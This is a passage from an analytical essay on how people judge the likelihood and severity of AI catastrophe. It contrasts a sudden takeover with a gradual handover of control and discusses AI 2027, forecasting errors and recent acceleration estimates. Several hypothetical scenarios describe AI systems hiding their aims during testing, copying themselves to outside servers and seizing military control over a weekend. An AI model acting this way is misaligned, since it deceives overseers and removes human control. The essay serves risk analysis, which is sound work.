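Films might instead make takeover seem less likely. A person who notices that their picture of a takeover comes from *The Terminator* may decide not to take it seriously. Bareis and colleagues remark that takeover scenarios can sound like the plots of science-fiction blockbusters, and this is a common reason for dismissing them. If many people reason like this, films make takeover easier to imagine but harder to believe, and the handover story gains credibility because it is too undramatic to resemble a film.

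The correction should be modest. Screenwriters choose stories because they are exciting, so a film about AI takeover is hardly evidence for or against it. If a film raises someone's estimate of the chance of takeover from 5% to 8%, they should go back to 5%. Going down to 1% because takeover resembles a film plot would be a new mistake. The Apollo programme was no less likely to happen because it resembled Jules Verne's 1865 novel about a voyage to the Moon.

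If Olive's worry about genies and gods is right, takeover's resemblance to fiction makes the number of people who find it plausible weaker evidence for it. The resemblance does not affect the strength of the arguments about how an AI system might develop unintended aims.

Whether people correct for a film's influence too much, too little or not at all is an empirical question. Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants could not remove the influence of memorable deaths when told to, so viewers may also fail to correct for a film by the right amount. In a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. Among the heaviest consumers of science fiction, the link was stronger when the survey first reminded them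 of popular culture. This is the opposite of discounting the films, although the study measured attitudes to weapons rather than estimates of probability.

Politicians have not been put off entirely. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. But she could have meant extinction by any route, and a politician may accept such a warning more readily if it doesn't mention robots.

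Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same takeover story, reminding one group that it resembles a well-known film, and comparing their estimates of how likely the story is. Two more groups could read the handover story, with and without a mention of *WALL-E*, to see whether any resemblance to fiction lowers an estimate or only resemblance to a takeover film does. No such experiment seems to have been published, so whether the science-fiction discount exists, and how large it is, is still a guess.

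## How people judge harm with no culprit and no single moment

Someone who found both stories equally easy to picture might still react more strongly to the takeover, because it has a culprit and a date and the handover has neither. These are separate features, and a catastrophe can have one without the other:

| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile agent | The takeover story | A misaligned system hides its aims and spends twenty years gaining influence over firms and ministries |
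| No hostile agent | Two frightened governments go to war because AI has made their missiles easier to find | The handover story |

If people react weakly to the handover because it has no culprit, they should also react weakly to the missile war. If the reason is that it has no date, they should also react weakly to the patient misaligned system. The evidence about culprits is better than the evidence about dates, because psychologists have varied the culprit in experiments while keeping the damage the same.

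### Harm that somebody meant

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people think a harm is larger when somebody intended it. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that the executive had made a mistake, and others that the executive had done it on purpose so that employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but the second group rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

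A rating like this is hard to interpret because people may use a high number to express disapproval, so another experiment used a task with a correct answer. Fifty-five people read about a water shortage and then saw a list of the damages flash past, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. The damages totaled $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, while people who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water estimated $5,120, which is 79% too high.

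People still overestimated the harm when Ames and Fiske offered them money for accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, they also overestimated it when they had a separate space for punitive damages, where anyone who wanted to punish the man could have done so.

Scientific American says the comparison group's story was about a man who diverted the river by accident, but *Intent to Harm* and the same association's *Budgets and Biases* say it was about a natural disaster. If so, the two groups' stories differed in whether a person caused the shortage as well as in whether anyone meant harm. The experiment with the chief executive isolates intent better because the same person made the same investment in both versions.

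Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate the damage because they want to blame someone, and in their data this motive statistically accounted for the whole effect. They measured the motive more directly in a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), where people who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks.

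Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms. The judges and attorneys rated intentional harms about as severe as the comparison group did but accidental harms as less severe, so their gap was wider. But lawyers learn to care about intent, so AI researchers may not share this pattern.

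### Who the culprit is in each AI story

The handover story falls between a drought and a deliberate diversion. Its executives and ministers knowingly hand work to AI systems, but the loss of control is a by-product that none of them wants. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that people judge an action more leniently when it produces harm as a by-product than when it produces harm directly. Theеffect appeared among both 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. If people blame the executives less for this reason, and blame inflates estimates of damage, then the handover will seem less bad than a takeover with the same ending. This prediction combines results from different experiments and is not established.

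The prediction also depends on the reader. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may see the handover as something greedy executives knowingly did to everyone else. The story then has a culprit, and the same motive to blame would make its harm seem larger than it is.

The takeover scenario could lose its culprit in a similar way. The wrongdoers in Ames and Fiske's experiments were human, and a reader who thinks of an AI system as a faulty machine may see the takeover as an industrial accident. Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, found that people expected a video to affect others more strongly if they chose it themselves than if a computer picked it at random. A computer choosing at random is very different from a system with its own aims, but the result suggests that readers' judgments depend heavily on whether they see the system as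 an agent. The result also held for pleasant videos, so a wish to blame can't be the only reason intention makes an effect seem larger.

The severity of the ending also limits the effect. People could add $2,258 to a loss of $2,862 because the true figure left plenty of room above it. A reader who thinks permanent loss of human control is already about as bad as anything can be has little room to exaggerate it. The effect should be easier to find with milder endings, such as the version of gradual disempowerment in which people stay rich and comfortable but have little influence.

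### Gilbert's four features

Intention is the first item on a longer list by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who asked in a Los Angeles Times essay why people worried more about terrorism than about global warming. Gilbert also posted the essay on a blog hosted by Random House, under the title *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). On this account, human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features:

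- somebody intends the harm;
- it offends people's moral feelings;
- it is immediate;
- it arrives abruptly.

The essay supports this argument with examples but no experiments. Gilbert notes that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million. Los Angeles drivers put up with a large increase in traffic over several decades, and Gilbert thinks they would have revolted if it had happened in a day.

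The anthrax example has another explanation. An attacker who has killed five people may be planning to kill five thousand, so last year's deaths are a poor guide to next year's. Ordinary influenza involves no such planning. Some extra worry about a hostile agent is therefore reasonable, including a misaligned AI system that looks for gaps in its developers' defences. This reasoning applies less clearly to the handover, although firms do look for gaps in regulations, and competition rewards the ones that find them.

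Gilbert's list is still useful because it distinguishes immediate threats from abrupt ones. A sudden takeover could be fifteen years away, while a gradual handover could already have begun, and people who feel its early effects may be quite alarmed. Gilbert discussed a similar case in KSJD's radio interview *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains* (2019). When the interviewer mentioned farmers with ruined crops, Gilbert replied that these were the people who were "up in arms", as the theory predicts, though they were still a small minority.

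Neither story clearly provokes more moral offence. Many people find it offensive for a company to replace its staff with software, even though no hostile machine is involved. So of the features on the list, intention and abruptness predict a stronger reaction to takeover, while the other two don't clearly predict a stronger reaction to either story.

### Many deaths at once

Slovic's research on dread suggests another reason why a sudden catastrophe might cause more alarm. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, reproduces Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards. The map has two dimensions, derived from 15 characteristics such as whether people can control their exposure. Hazards high on the first dimension, dread, seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, such as nuclear fallout and nerve gas. Hazards high on the second seem new and poorly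 understood, and their effects are hard to detect.

A takeover would probably rank high on both dimensions. The handover would rank high on the second, but its rank on the first depends on how much control people think they have. Weber makes this point about climate change, which seems controllable if people picture it as a slow rise in temperature, because anyone who gets too hot in Miami can move to Vancouver. Some of this control may be an illusion. Similarly, a reader of the handover story may stay calm because they think a ministry can always hire people again. In the story it can't, so this reader is reacting to a less serious scenario than the one described.

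The number of deaths doesn't explain dread on its own. Some analysts proposed that the social cost of an accident that kills $N$ people is proportional to $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total death toll. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, one accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of about 251, while a hundred accidents that kill one person each have a total of 100. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue against using any function of $N$, partly because accidents can signal future trouble. A bus crash that kills thirty people may reveal little about the safety of other buses, whereas a fault that kills one person in a new kind of reactor may mean that every reactor of that kind is unsafe.

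People have good reason to react strongly to a small AI incident if it reveals something about many systems. But most steps in the handover story are not incidents. A purchasing system that works well, for example, doesn't look like a warning. People may respond correctly to every signal and still underestimate the handover because it produces so few.

Fear of a disaster stops rising at a fairly low death toll. In *The Risks We Dread* (2012), Galesic and Garcia-Retamero told randomly chosen groups that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. On a scale from 0 to 10, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but about the same for 1,000 as for 100. They found the same pattern with a leak of poisonous fumes and an earthquake. If fear levels off this early, people are unlikely to fear a catastrophe that ruins every country much more than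 one that ruins a single country.

These experiments varied how many people died, not how quickly. Comparing public reactions to terrorism and diabetes doesn't isolate speed either, because the two differ in many other ways, including the age of the victims and how much control people feel they have. A direct test would keep the cause, the victims and the number of deaths the same, and tell one group that the deaths happen over one week and another that they happen over ten years.

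### Whether sudden losses are really worse

People who fear a sudden loss of life more than an equal but gradual one may be right. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated how a population is affected by an event that kills 100 people at once and by one that kills 10 a year for ten years. They did not test anyone's judgement. They argue that people who die early also miss the chance to have children, so a sudden loss reduces the population sooner.

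In the simplest example from Bodemer and colleagues, a population of 40 includes ten young adults, each of whom has one child per time step. If five young adults die at the first step, the population falls to 30 by the second step and stays there. If one young adult dies at each of the first five steps, the population doesn't reach 30 until the sixth. The sudden event loses 20 more people-years (one person alive for one year) than the gradual one. When Bodemer and colleagues used the real population of the United States, the sudden event also lost more people-years, whichever age group it struck, and the difference lasted at least a century. But in a smaller simulated population, the difference sometimes reversed when the victims were old.

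This argument has less force when the loss is permanent. In the simple example, both populations end at 30, so each loses another ten people-years at every later step, while the difference between their total losses stays at 20. After a hundred steps, the total loss is about 995 people-years for the sudden event and 975 for the slow one. Similarly, if a three-week takeover and a twenty-year handover start on the same day and neither is reversible, the handover leaves people with at most twenty more years of partial control. Those years matter a lot to the people who live through them, but they are a small part of a permanent loss.

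### Risks that people know from statistics

Weber attributes weak alarm about slow risks to how people learn about these risks. Weber argues that people worry much more about a risk when they experience it than when they learn about it from a description, and that they act because they worry. People often encounter slow risks only as statistics about a distant future.

In an experiment with cards, people were more willing to risk a rare bad result when they had learned the payoffs by sampling than when they had seen them in a chart. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 cards paid $10 and 5 paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Some people sampled both decks for as long as they liked before choosing one for a real draw, and only 24% chose the safe deck. Others saw pie charts of the payoffs, and 72% chose the safe deck. People who learn from experience give more weight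 to recent results, and a rare bad result usually isn't recent. When one does happen, they give it too much weight for a while.

In the handover story, each decision to use an AI system resembles drawing another $10 card. The purchasing system saves money, then the hiring system does, and nobody has a bad experience that would make them cautious. In the experiment, a long run of good draws was evidence about the deck because the cards never changed. But the risk in the handover story grows as people hand over more work, so early successes are poor evidence about what will happen later.

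The takeover story has the same problem until its last three weeks, because the system behaves well during testing. Experience would therefore lead people to worry too little about both stories. But the takeover story, unlike the diffuse one, can include small precursors with clear dates. After one of these, people might worry too much about takeover, then gradually too little again if nothing else happened. A study of public concern could find either error, depending on when researchers ran it.

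Worry about one risk can also displace worry about another. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions, first without a seasonal forecast and then with a forecast of bad weather. The forecast made them worry more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. If this carries over to AI, a frightening incident could draw attention away from structural risk even though it gave no evidence that structural risk had fallen. It might not carry over, because politics and weather are separate subjects, while both scenarios concern AI, and a person who becomes alarmed about AI may start worrying about both.

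People may also stop after taking one precaution. Farmers who worried about global warming tended to change their production methods, change their pricing or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one. Weber suggests that the first action relieves the worry that motivated it. A government that required an off switch for advanced AI systems might similarly feel that it had dealt with the risk from AI, even though the switch wouldn't help a ministry that can't work without the system.

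### Concern is not probability

What people reported in these studies limits what the results can show about AI:

| Study | What people reported or chose | Closest kind of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske (2013) | How large a harm was | Severity |
| *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* | How severe a harm was | Severity |
| Ames and Fiske (2015) | Whether to spend time on blame or on something else | Attention |
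| *The Risks We Dread* | How afraid they would be | Attention |
| The Argentine farmers | How much they worried | Attention |
| The card decks | Which deck to draw from | Influence of a known or sampled probability on a choice |

None of these studies measured how likely people thought an uncertain catastrophe was. The water shortage had already happened, so its probability was not in doubt. The people who rated their fear of a disease, a leak or an earthquake had already read how many deaths to expect in their town. The card experiment comes closest, but the people who saw pie charts knew the exact odds, so their choices show how they used a probability rather than how they estimated one.

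The studies therefore better support the claim that people may pay too little attention to structural risk, and perhaps underrate its severity, than the claim that they think it too unlikely. A person can find takeover much more frightening than the handover and still think it less likely. Fear might indirectly raise people's estimates of the probability of takeover, for instance if frightened people read more about it and examples then come to mind more easily (availability), but that would need separate evidence.

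It is also uncertain whether seeing a harm as more severe leads governments to spend more on preventing it. Ames and Fiske suggest that governments sometimes spend too much on murder and terrorism, compared with malnutrition and global warming, because intention makes the harm seem larger. But their experiments didn't involve budgets, and governments have other reasons to spend money on murder and terrorism, such as deterring potential offenders.

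It is reasonable, not biased, to be less concerned about a slow process than a sudden one if people can correct the slow one along the way. How much less depends on how likely they are to do so. Weber calls weak concern about global warming ultimately self-correcting, because people will notice the damage, but adds that they may notice too late. For AI, Davidson is more hopeful about correction than Kulveit and colleagues are. In either case, the chance of correction affects how likely a handover is to reach its end, but doesn't make the outcome any less bad if it does.

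### When a slow loss ends in a seizure

Suppose that twenty years into the handover story, an AI system plans all of an army's supplies and movements and has aims that nobody intended. Over one weekend it locks out the last human officers, who can't resist because none of them knows how to move fuel or food without it.

Suppose people lose 90% of their influence over twenty years, without anyone meaning harm, and an AI system then seizes the rest in a weekend. The gradual loss does nine times as much damage as the seizure. But the seizure has a culprit and a date, so most people would probably remember the weekend and blame the system. If Ames and Fiske's result carries over, they would also exaggerate how much damage the system did that weekend.

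Focusing on the weekend could still be right if, on the Friday, the officers could still have recovered most of their influence, perhaps by spending five years retraining people. In that case, the seizure made a reversible loss permanent. If they had no real chance of recovery by then, the decisive loss came earlier, and the seizure only made it visible. People who judge the case therefore need to know how likely recovery was on the Friday, which they can't learn from a vivid account of the weekend.

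How the mixed case is classified can also change which risk looks larger. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a takeover without a long handover, 3% to a handover that never ends in a seizure, and 3% to the mixed case. If the mixed case counts as a takeover because of how it ends, takeover gets 7% and the handover 3%. If it counts as a handover because a long handover came first, takeover gets 4% and the handover 6%. The person's beliefs and the 10% total are the same either way. Either fixing the system's aims or keeping enough officers who can run the army without it might have been enough to prevent the mixed case.

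## Detailed stories, long chains of steps and many separate paths

A takeover that grows out of a twenty-year handover is one kind of takeover, so anyone who gives it a 3% chance must give takeover in general at least 3%. This follows from the coherence rule that $P(A\text{ and }B)$ cannot exceed $P(A)$. An extra detail can only exclude possible futures, so it can't make a story more probable. But details can make a story more convincing, and psychologists have found that people often break the rule when the details fit together well.

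This error doesn't always favour takeover, even though the best-known takeover scenario is far more detailed than most accounts of structural risk. Critics who break a story into steps can make the opposite error, and a structural scenario also has many steps once somebody writes them down.

### Linda, Poland and a flood

Tversky and Kahneman set out the evidence in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judged whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% picked the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.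 They thought people were judging each option by how well it resembled the description. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the resemblance while lowering the probability.

Their questions about future events are closer to forecasts about AI. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events that might happen the next year. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the North American flood and 3.1% for the California one. Since California is in North America, the first estimate should have been at least as high as the second.

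That summer Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (Retellings often give 1% and 4%, which is a similar ratio.)

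Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and either group may have been further from the truth. A student asked about floods in general may have forgotten about earthquakes and answered too low. An analyst asked only about a diplomatic break may also have answered too low, because they could think of no reason for one, whereas the version that mentioned Poland included one. A detailed story can therefore correct an estimate that would have been too low, as well as inflate one that would have been about right.

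### What people take the question to mean

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999) that many of these answers are intelligent readings of an ambiguous question. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible, or supported by evidence, and the description of Linda does support her being a feminist. People also expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, and Linda's biography is irrelevant if the question is just about the logic of "and". The word "and" is ambiguous too, since a shop's sale on "shoes and coats" covers anything that is either a shoe or a coat.

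Some of the mistakes depend on wording. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the plain option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, the error became less common, but 57% of people still made it. In another experiment, participants imagined 100 people who fit Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only about 20% gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers.

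Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether asking for numbers of people removed the effect, so they ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They agreed on the tests beforehand and published the results in 2001. Hertwig had proposed two phrases, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "feminist bank tellers", that can hardly be read as meaning "or". Asking for numbers of people did not reliably remove the effect, which persisted under some wordings and disappeared under others. The two sides still interpreted this differently.

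The objection is weaker against the flood and Poland experiments. Participants answered in percentages, which leaves less room to read "probable" as "plausible". And they never saw the two versions side by side, so they had no reason to think the plain version meant a flood without an earthquake. Most people also come across AI scenarios one at a time.

But the objection is a useful warning about interpreting readers' reactions. Someone who calls a takeover scenario "plausible" may only mean that no step in it is absurd, and may not have given it a probability at all, let alone one that is too high.

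### A takeover with dates

Much of the argument about detail in AI forecasting concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes an invented company, OpenBrain, that trains a series of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. Agent-1 is "great at helping with AI research" by late 2025. Agent-2 learns continuously from January 2027, and a few months later Agent-3 does part of its thinking in a form that people can't read. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human speed. Agent-5 outperforms the best people in every field. In the "race" ending, humanity is gone by 2035 and the Earth is covered in datacentres and laboratories that serve Agent-4's aims. The other ending, "slowdown", is more hopeful.

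Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that, when they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. So they thought it more likely than not that the real events would happen later than in the scenario.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction whose force comes from its narrative techniques. It reminded him of the Linda problem, because "humans love concrete vivid scenarios" but are not so good at estimating probabilities from them.

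The comparison with Linda needs more evidence than Marcus gives. A reader of *AI 2027* commits the conjunction fallacy if they consider its story more likely than takeover in general. A reader who finishes it, raises their estimate of takeover by any route from 5% to 10%, and gives the exact story one chance in a million has not committed the fallacy. The increase may still be a mistake, because the story may have made takeover easier to imagine without giving any new reason to expect it. But the story may also have drawn attention to a real route that the reader had overlooked, as the earthquake might have done for a student thinking about floods.

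Marcus then argued that the story depends on a series of unlikely things, among them reliable AI agents, new ways for AI systems to reason and remember, particular political choices, particular motives in the machines, and humans who give in without resisting. He supposed there were eight such conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he thought generous, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent. The chance of all eight is then $0.05^8$, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of the story's ending coming true within a decade was indistinguishable from zero, and that being hit by an asteroid was far more likely.

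In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo agreed that the probability of the scenario happening exactly as written is "extremely small" and falls with every added claim. But he described the future as a branching tree and the scenario as his team's best guess at one branch. He expected many broad similarities between the story and what happens.

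He also thought that writing such a story teaches its writer something. While playing war games for the scenario, his team realised that advanced AI might produce working lie detectors. Two rival governments could then check each other's leaders daily for treaty violations, and a president could use them to test officials for loyalty. None of the team had been thinking about this before the games. Detail can be useful in this way even if the story is unlikely.

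### Which details carry the catastrophe

Marcus and Kokotajlo agree that the exact story will almost certainly not happen. That leaves the likelihood of a takeover largely open, because many of the details could change without preventing one. In *AI 2027*, for example, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that this was the team's best guess and that they weren't at all confident in it. If Vance's chance is 20%, including his win makes the exact story five times less likely, but the risk of takeover barely depends on who wins. An early draft also had a Californian AI safety bill pass. When the bill failed, the team changed that part and continued with the story.

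The conditions that Marcus names differ in the same way. Nearly any takeover of a country would seem to require a system that can carry out long tasks reliably and has a motive to seize control. But a particular method of reasoning is only one of several ways to build a capable system, and humans could fight and lose instead of surrendering. Multiplying by the chance of a peaceful surrender therefore gives the probability of a peaceful takeover, which is only part of the total probability of takeover.

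The same applies to dates. Marcus points out that if good research agents arrive late, everything after them in the story moves back too. This is a strong objection to the timeline in *AI 2027*, and it matters to anyone deciding what to do this year. But someone estimating the chance of a takeover by 2050 should still count one that happens in 2036, even though the published timeline would have been wrong at every step.

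### What a step is worth

Even if all eight conditions are necessary, the result depends enormously on what value each one gets:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Raising the probability of each step from 5% to 80% multiplies the answer by about four billion. Marcus's reasons for doubt, such as years of broken promises about driverless cars and persistent errors in language models, suggest that some steps are unlikely, or at least unlikely to happen on time. They don't show that the right value is 5% rather than 30%, and they don't apply equally to political choices and to software.

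The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. Suppose an analyst splits each of eight steps, each with an 80% chance, into two smaller ones. Each half should get about 89%, because $0.89\times0.89$ is about 0.8. If the analyst instead gives all sixteen steps 80%, because that still feels like "quite likely", the estimate for the whole chain falls from 17% to 2.8%, even though the scenario is the same.

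Independence is the least realistic of Marcus's assumptions. The general rule for a chain is

$P(A_1\text{ and }\dots\text{ and }A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$

where the bar means "given that". Each step after the first needs an estimate for a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened, and that world may be quite unlike the present one.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of eight steps independently has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Someone who estimates each step separately will correctly give it 50%, but multiplying those estimates gives 0.4%. The true chance of all eight is about 22%, more than fifty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the fast case. Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the chance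 of each step, given that the earlier ones happened, rises from 50% for the first to 82% for the second, 89% for the third and almost 90% from then on.

Dependence between steps can also lower a scenario's estimated probability, although people in disputes about AI mostly bring up conditional estimates to make scenarios look more probable. If a company caught an AI system copying itself to outside servers, frightened governments might order other systems switched off, which would make the rest of a takeover less likely. An analyst who ignored this reaction would overestimate the probability of a takeover.

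Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages an outcome requires, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a reassuringly small number. His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

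Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. But the flaw in the reasoning was visible beforehand. A candidate who has survived five stages is obviously popular and hard to beat, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be much higher than 50%. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give a stage 95% or more even when it deserves that, and that they forget the outcome can happen without one of the listed stages.

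The name can mislead, because multiplying probabilities is not a fallacy. Anyone who rejects a low estimate just because it came from many stages has abandoned the conjunction rule. A long chain with unbiased conditional estimates often has a tiny probability. The criticism is valid only if the critic can identify a stage whose estimate is too low, or a route to the outcome that bypasses a stage.

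### What happened to the early steps

Two of Marcus's doubts had dates, so events have tested them. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. He thought it far more likely that systems like Agent-1 would spend years as demos that engineers were still debugging.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, largely concede the point about its date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75% when more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. But AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. Their estimate of that speed-up for the end of 2025 was about the same as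 their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

The other doubt has held up less well. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The systems providing that assistance had moved past the demo stage well under two years after Marcus's essay.

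The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion.

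A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers were working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra's final figure is about ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone is working faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

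Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. In February this step had seemed behind schedule, but by November it seemed ahead, which also surprised the people who had written the scenario.

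Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress, with superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) furthest off. This is some evidence against assigning very low probabilities to steps about the pace of AI progress, but it isn't evidence about steps that involve what AI systems want or how governments react.

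Not every measure supports the scenario either. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that AI systems complete in *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as those the two companies reported. AI systems can evidently speed up research a great deal while remaining much less independent than the scenario supposes. This fits METR's finding, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

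How much this should change Marcus's number depends on whether the eight conditions are independent. If they were, replacing one 5% with 100% would raise the total to about 8 in 10 billion, which is still too small to matter. If they share a cause, evidence that one condition has been met makes the others more likely too. In the example with fast and slow worlds, learning that the first step has happened raises the chance of all eight from 22% to 43%.

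The main disagreement now is over how much evidence that AI is accelerating AI research should change estimates for later steps. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that this acceleration is happening, but argues that it is not evidence about whether automated research would lead to systems that beat human experts at everything. People who expect a long wait usually place the obstacle at this later step, for instance because data on subjects other than AI research is difficult to collect. On this view, the conditional estimate for the later step should not change. Lifland and colleagues think automated research leads to such systems fairly directly, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

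This evidence concerns how soon very capable AI might arrive, and both *AI 2027* and the handover story require very capable AI. None of it concerns the steps that make *AI 2027* a takeover story, in which an AI system hides its aims and then acts on them. METR's assessment is therefore a reason to expect both catastrophes sooner, but only a weak reason to change their order.

### The handover as a chain

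People rarely write gradual disempowerment as a list of conditions, but it has them. Going by the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and by Davidson's doubts about it, a lasting handover seems to need at least these:

1. AI systems become able to do most paid work and most official work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Firms and governments use them for it, even where customers or voters would prefer a person.
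3. People lose influence along with their work, and don't keep it through votes, property or law.
4. Those who see the problem can't agree to stop, because any firm or country that holds back falls behind.
5. Truthful AI advisers, who could warn leaders and citizens, don't change the outcome.
6. The loss becomes permanent before people reverse it.
7. No AI system or small group of humans seizes control first.

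If each of the seven steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all seven is 21%. At 5% each, it is about 8 in 10 billion. A critic could therefore treat the handover as Marcus treated *AI 2027*, and the same objections would apply. The steps depend on one another. Competition strong enough to make firms automate against their customers' wishes probably also makes it hard for countries to agree to stop, so the fourth step should get a higher probability once the second has happened. Other steps could make later ones less likely. If people lose influence quickly and painfully, they may organise against the change while they still can.

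The conjunction fallacy can also make the handover story seem more likely than it is. The story's steps explain one another, as the invasion of Poland explained the diplomatic break, and a reader who finds each step quite likely may conclude that the whole story is quite likely. Every decision in it has a sensible reason, so it is easy to agree with each one and forget that seven things have to go wrong.

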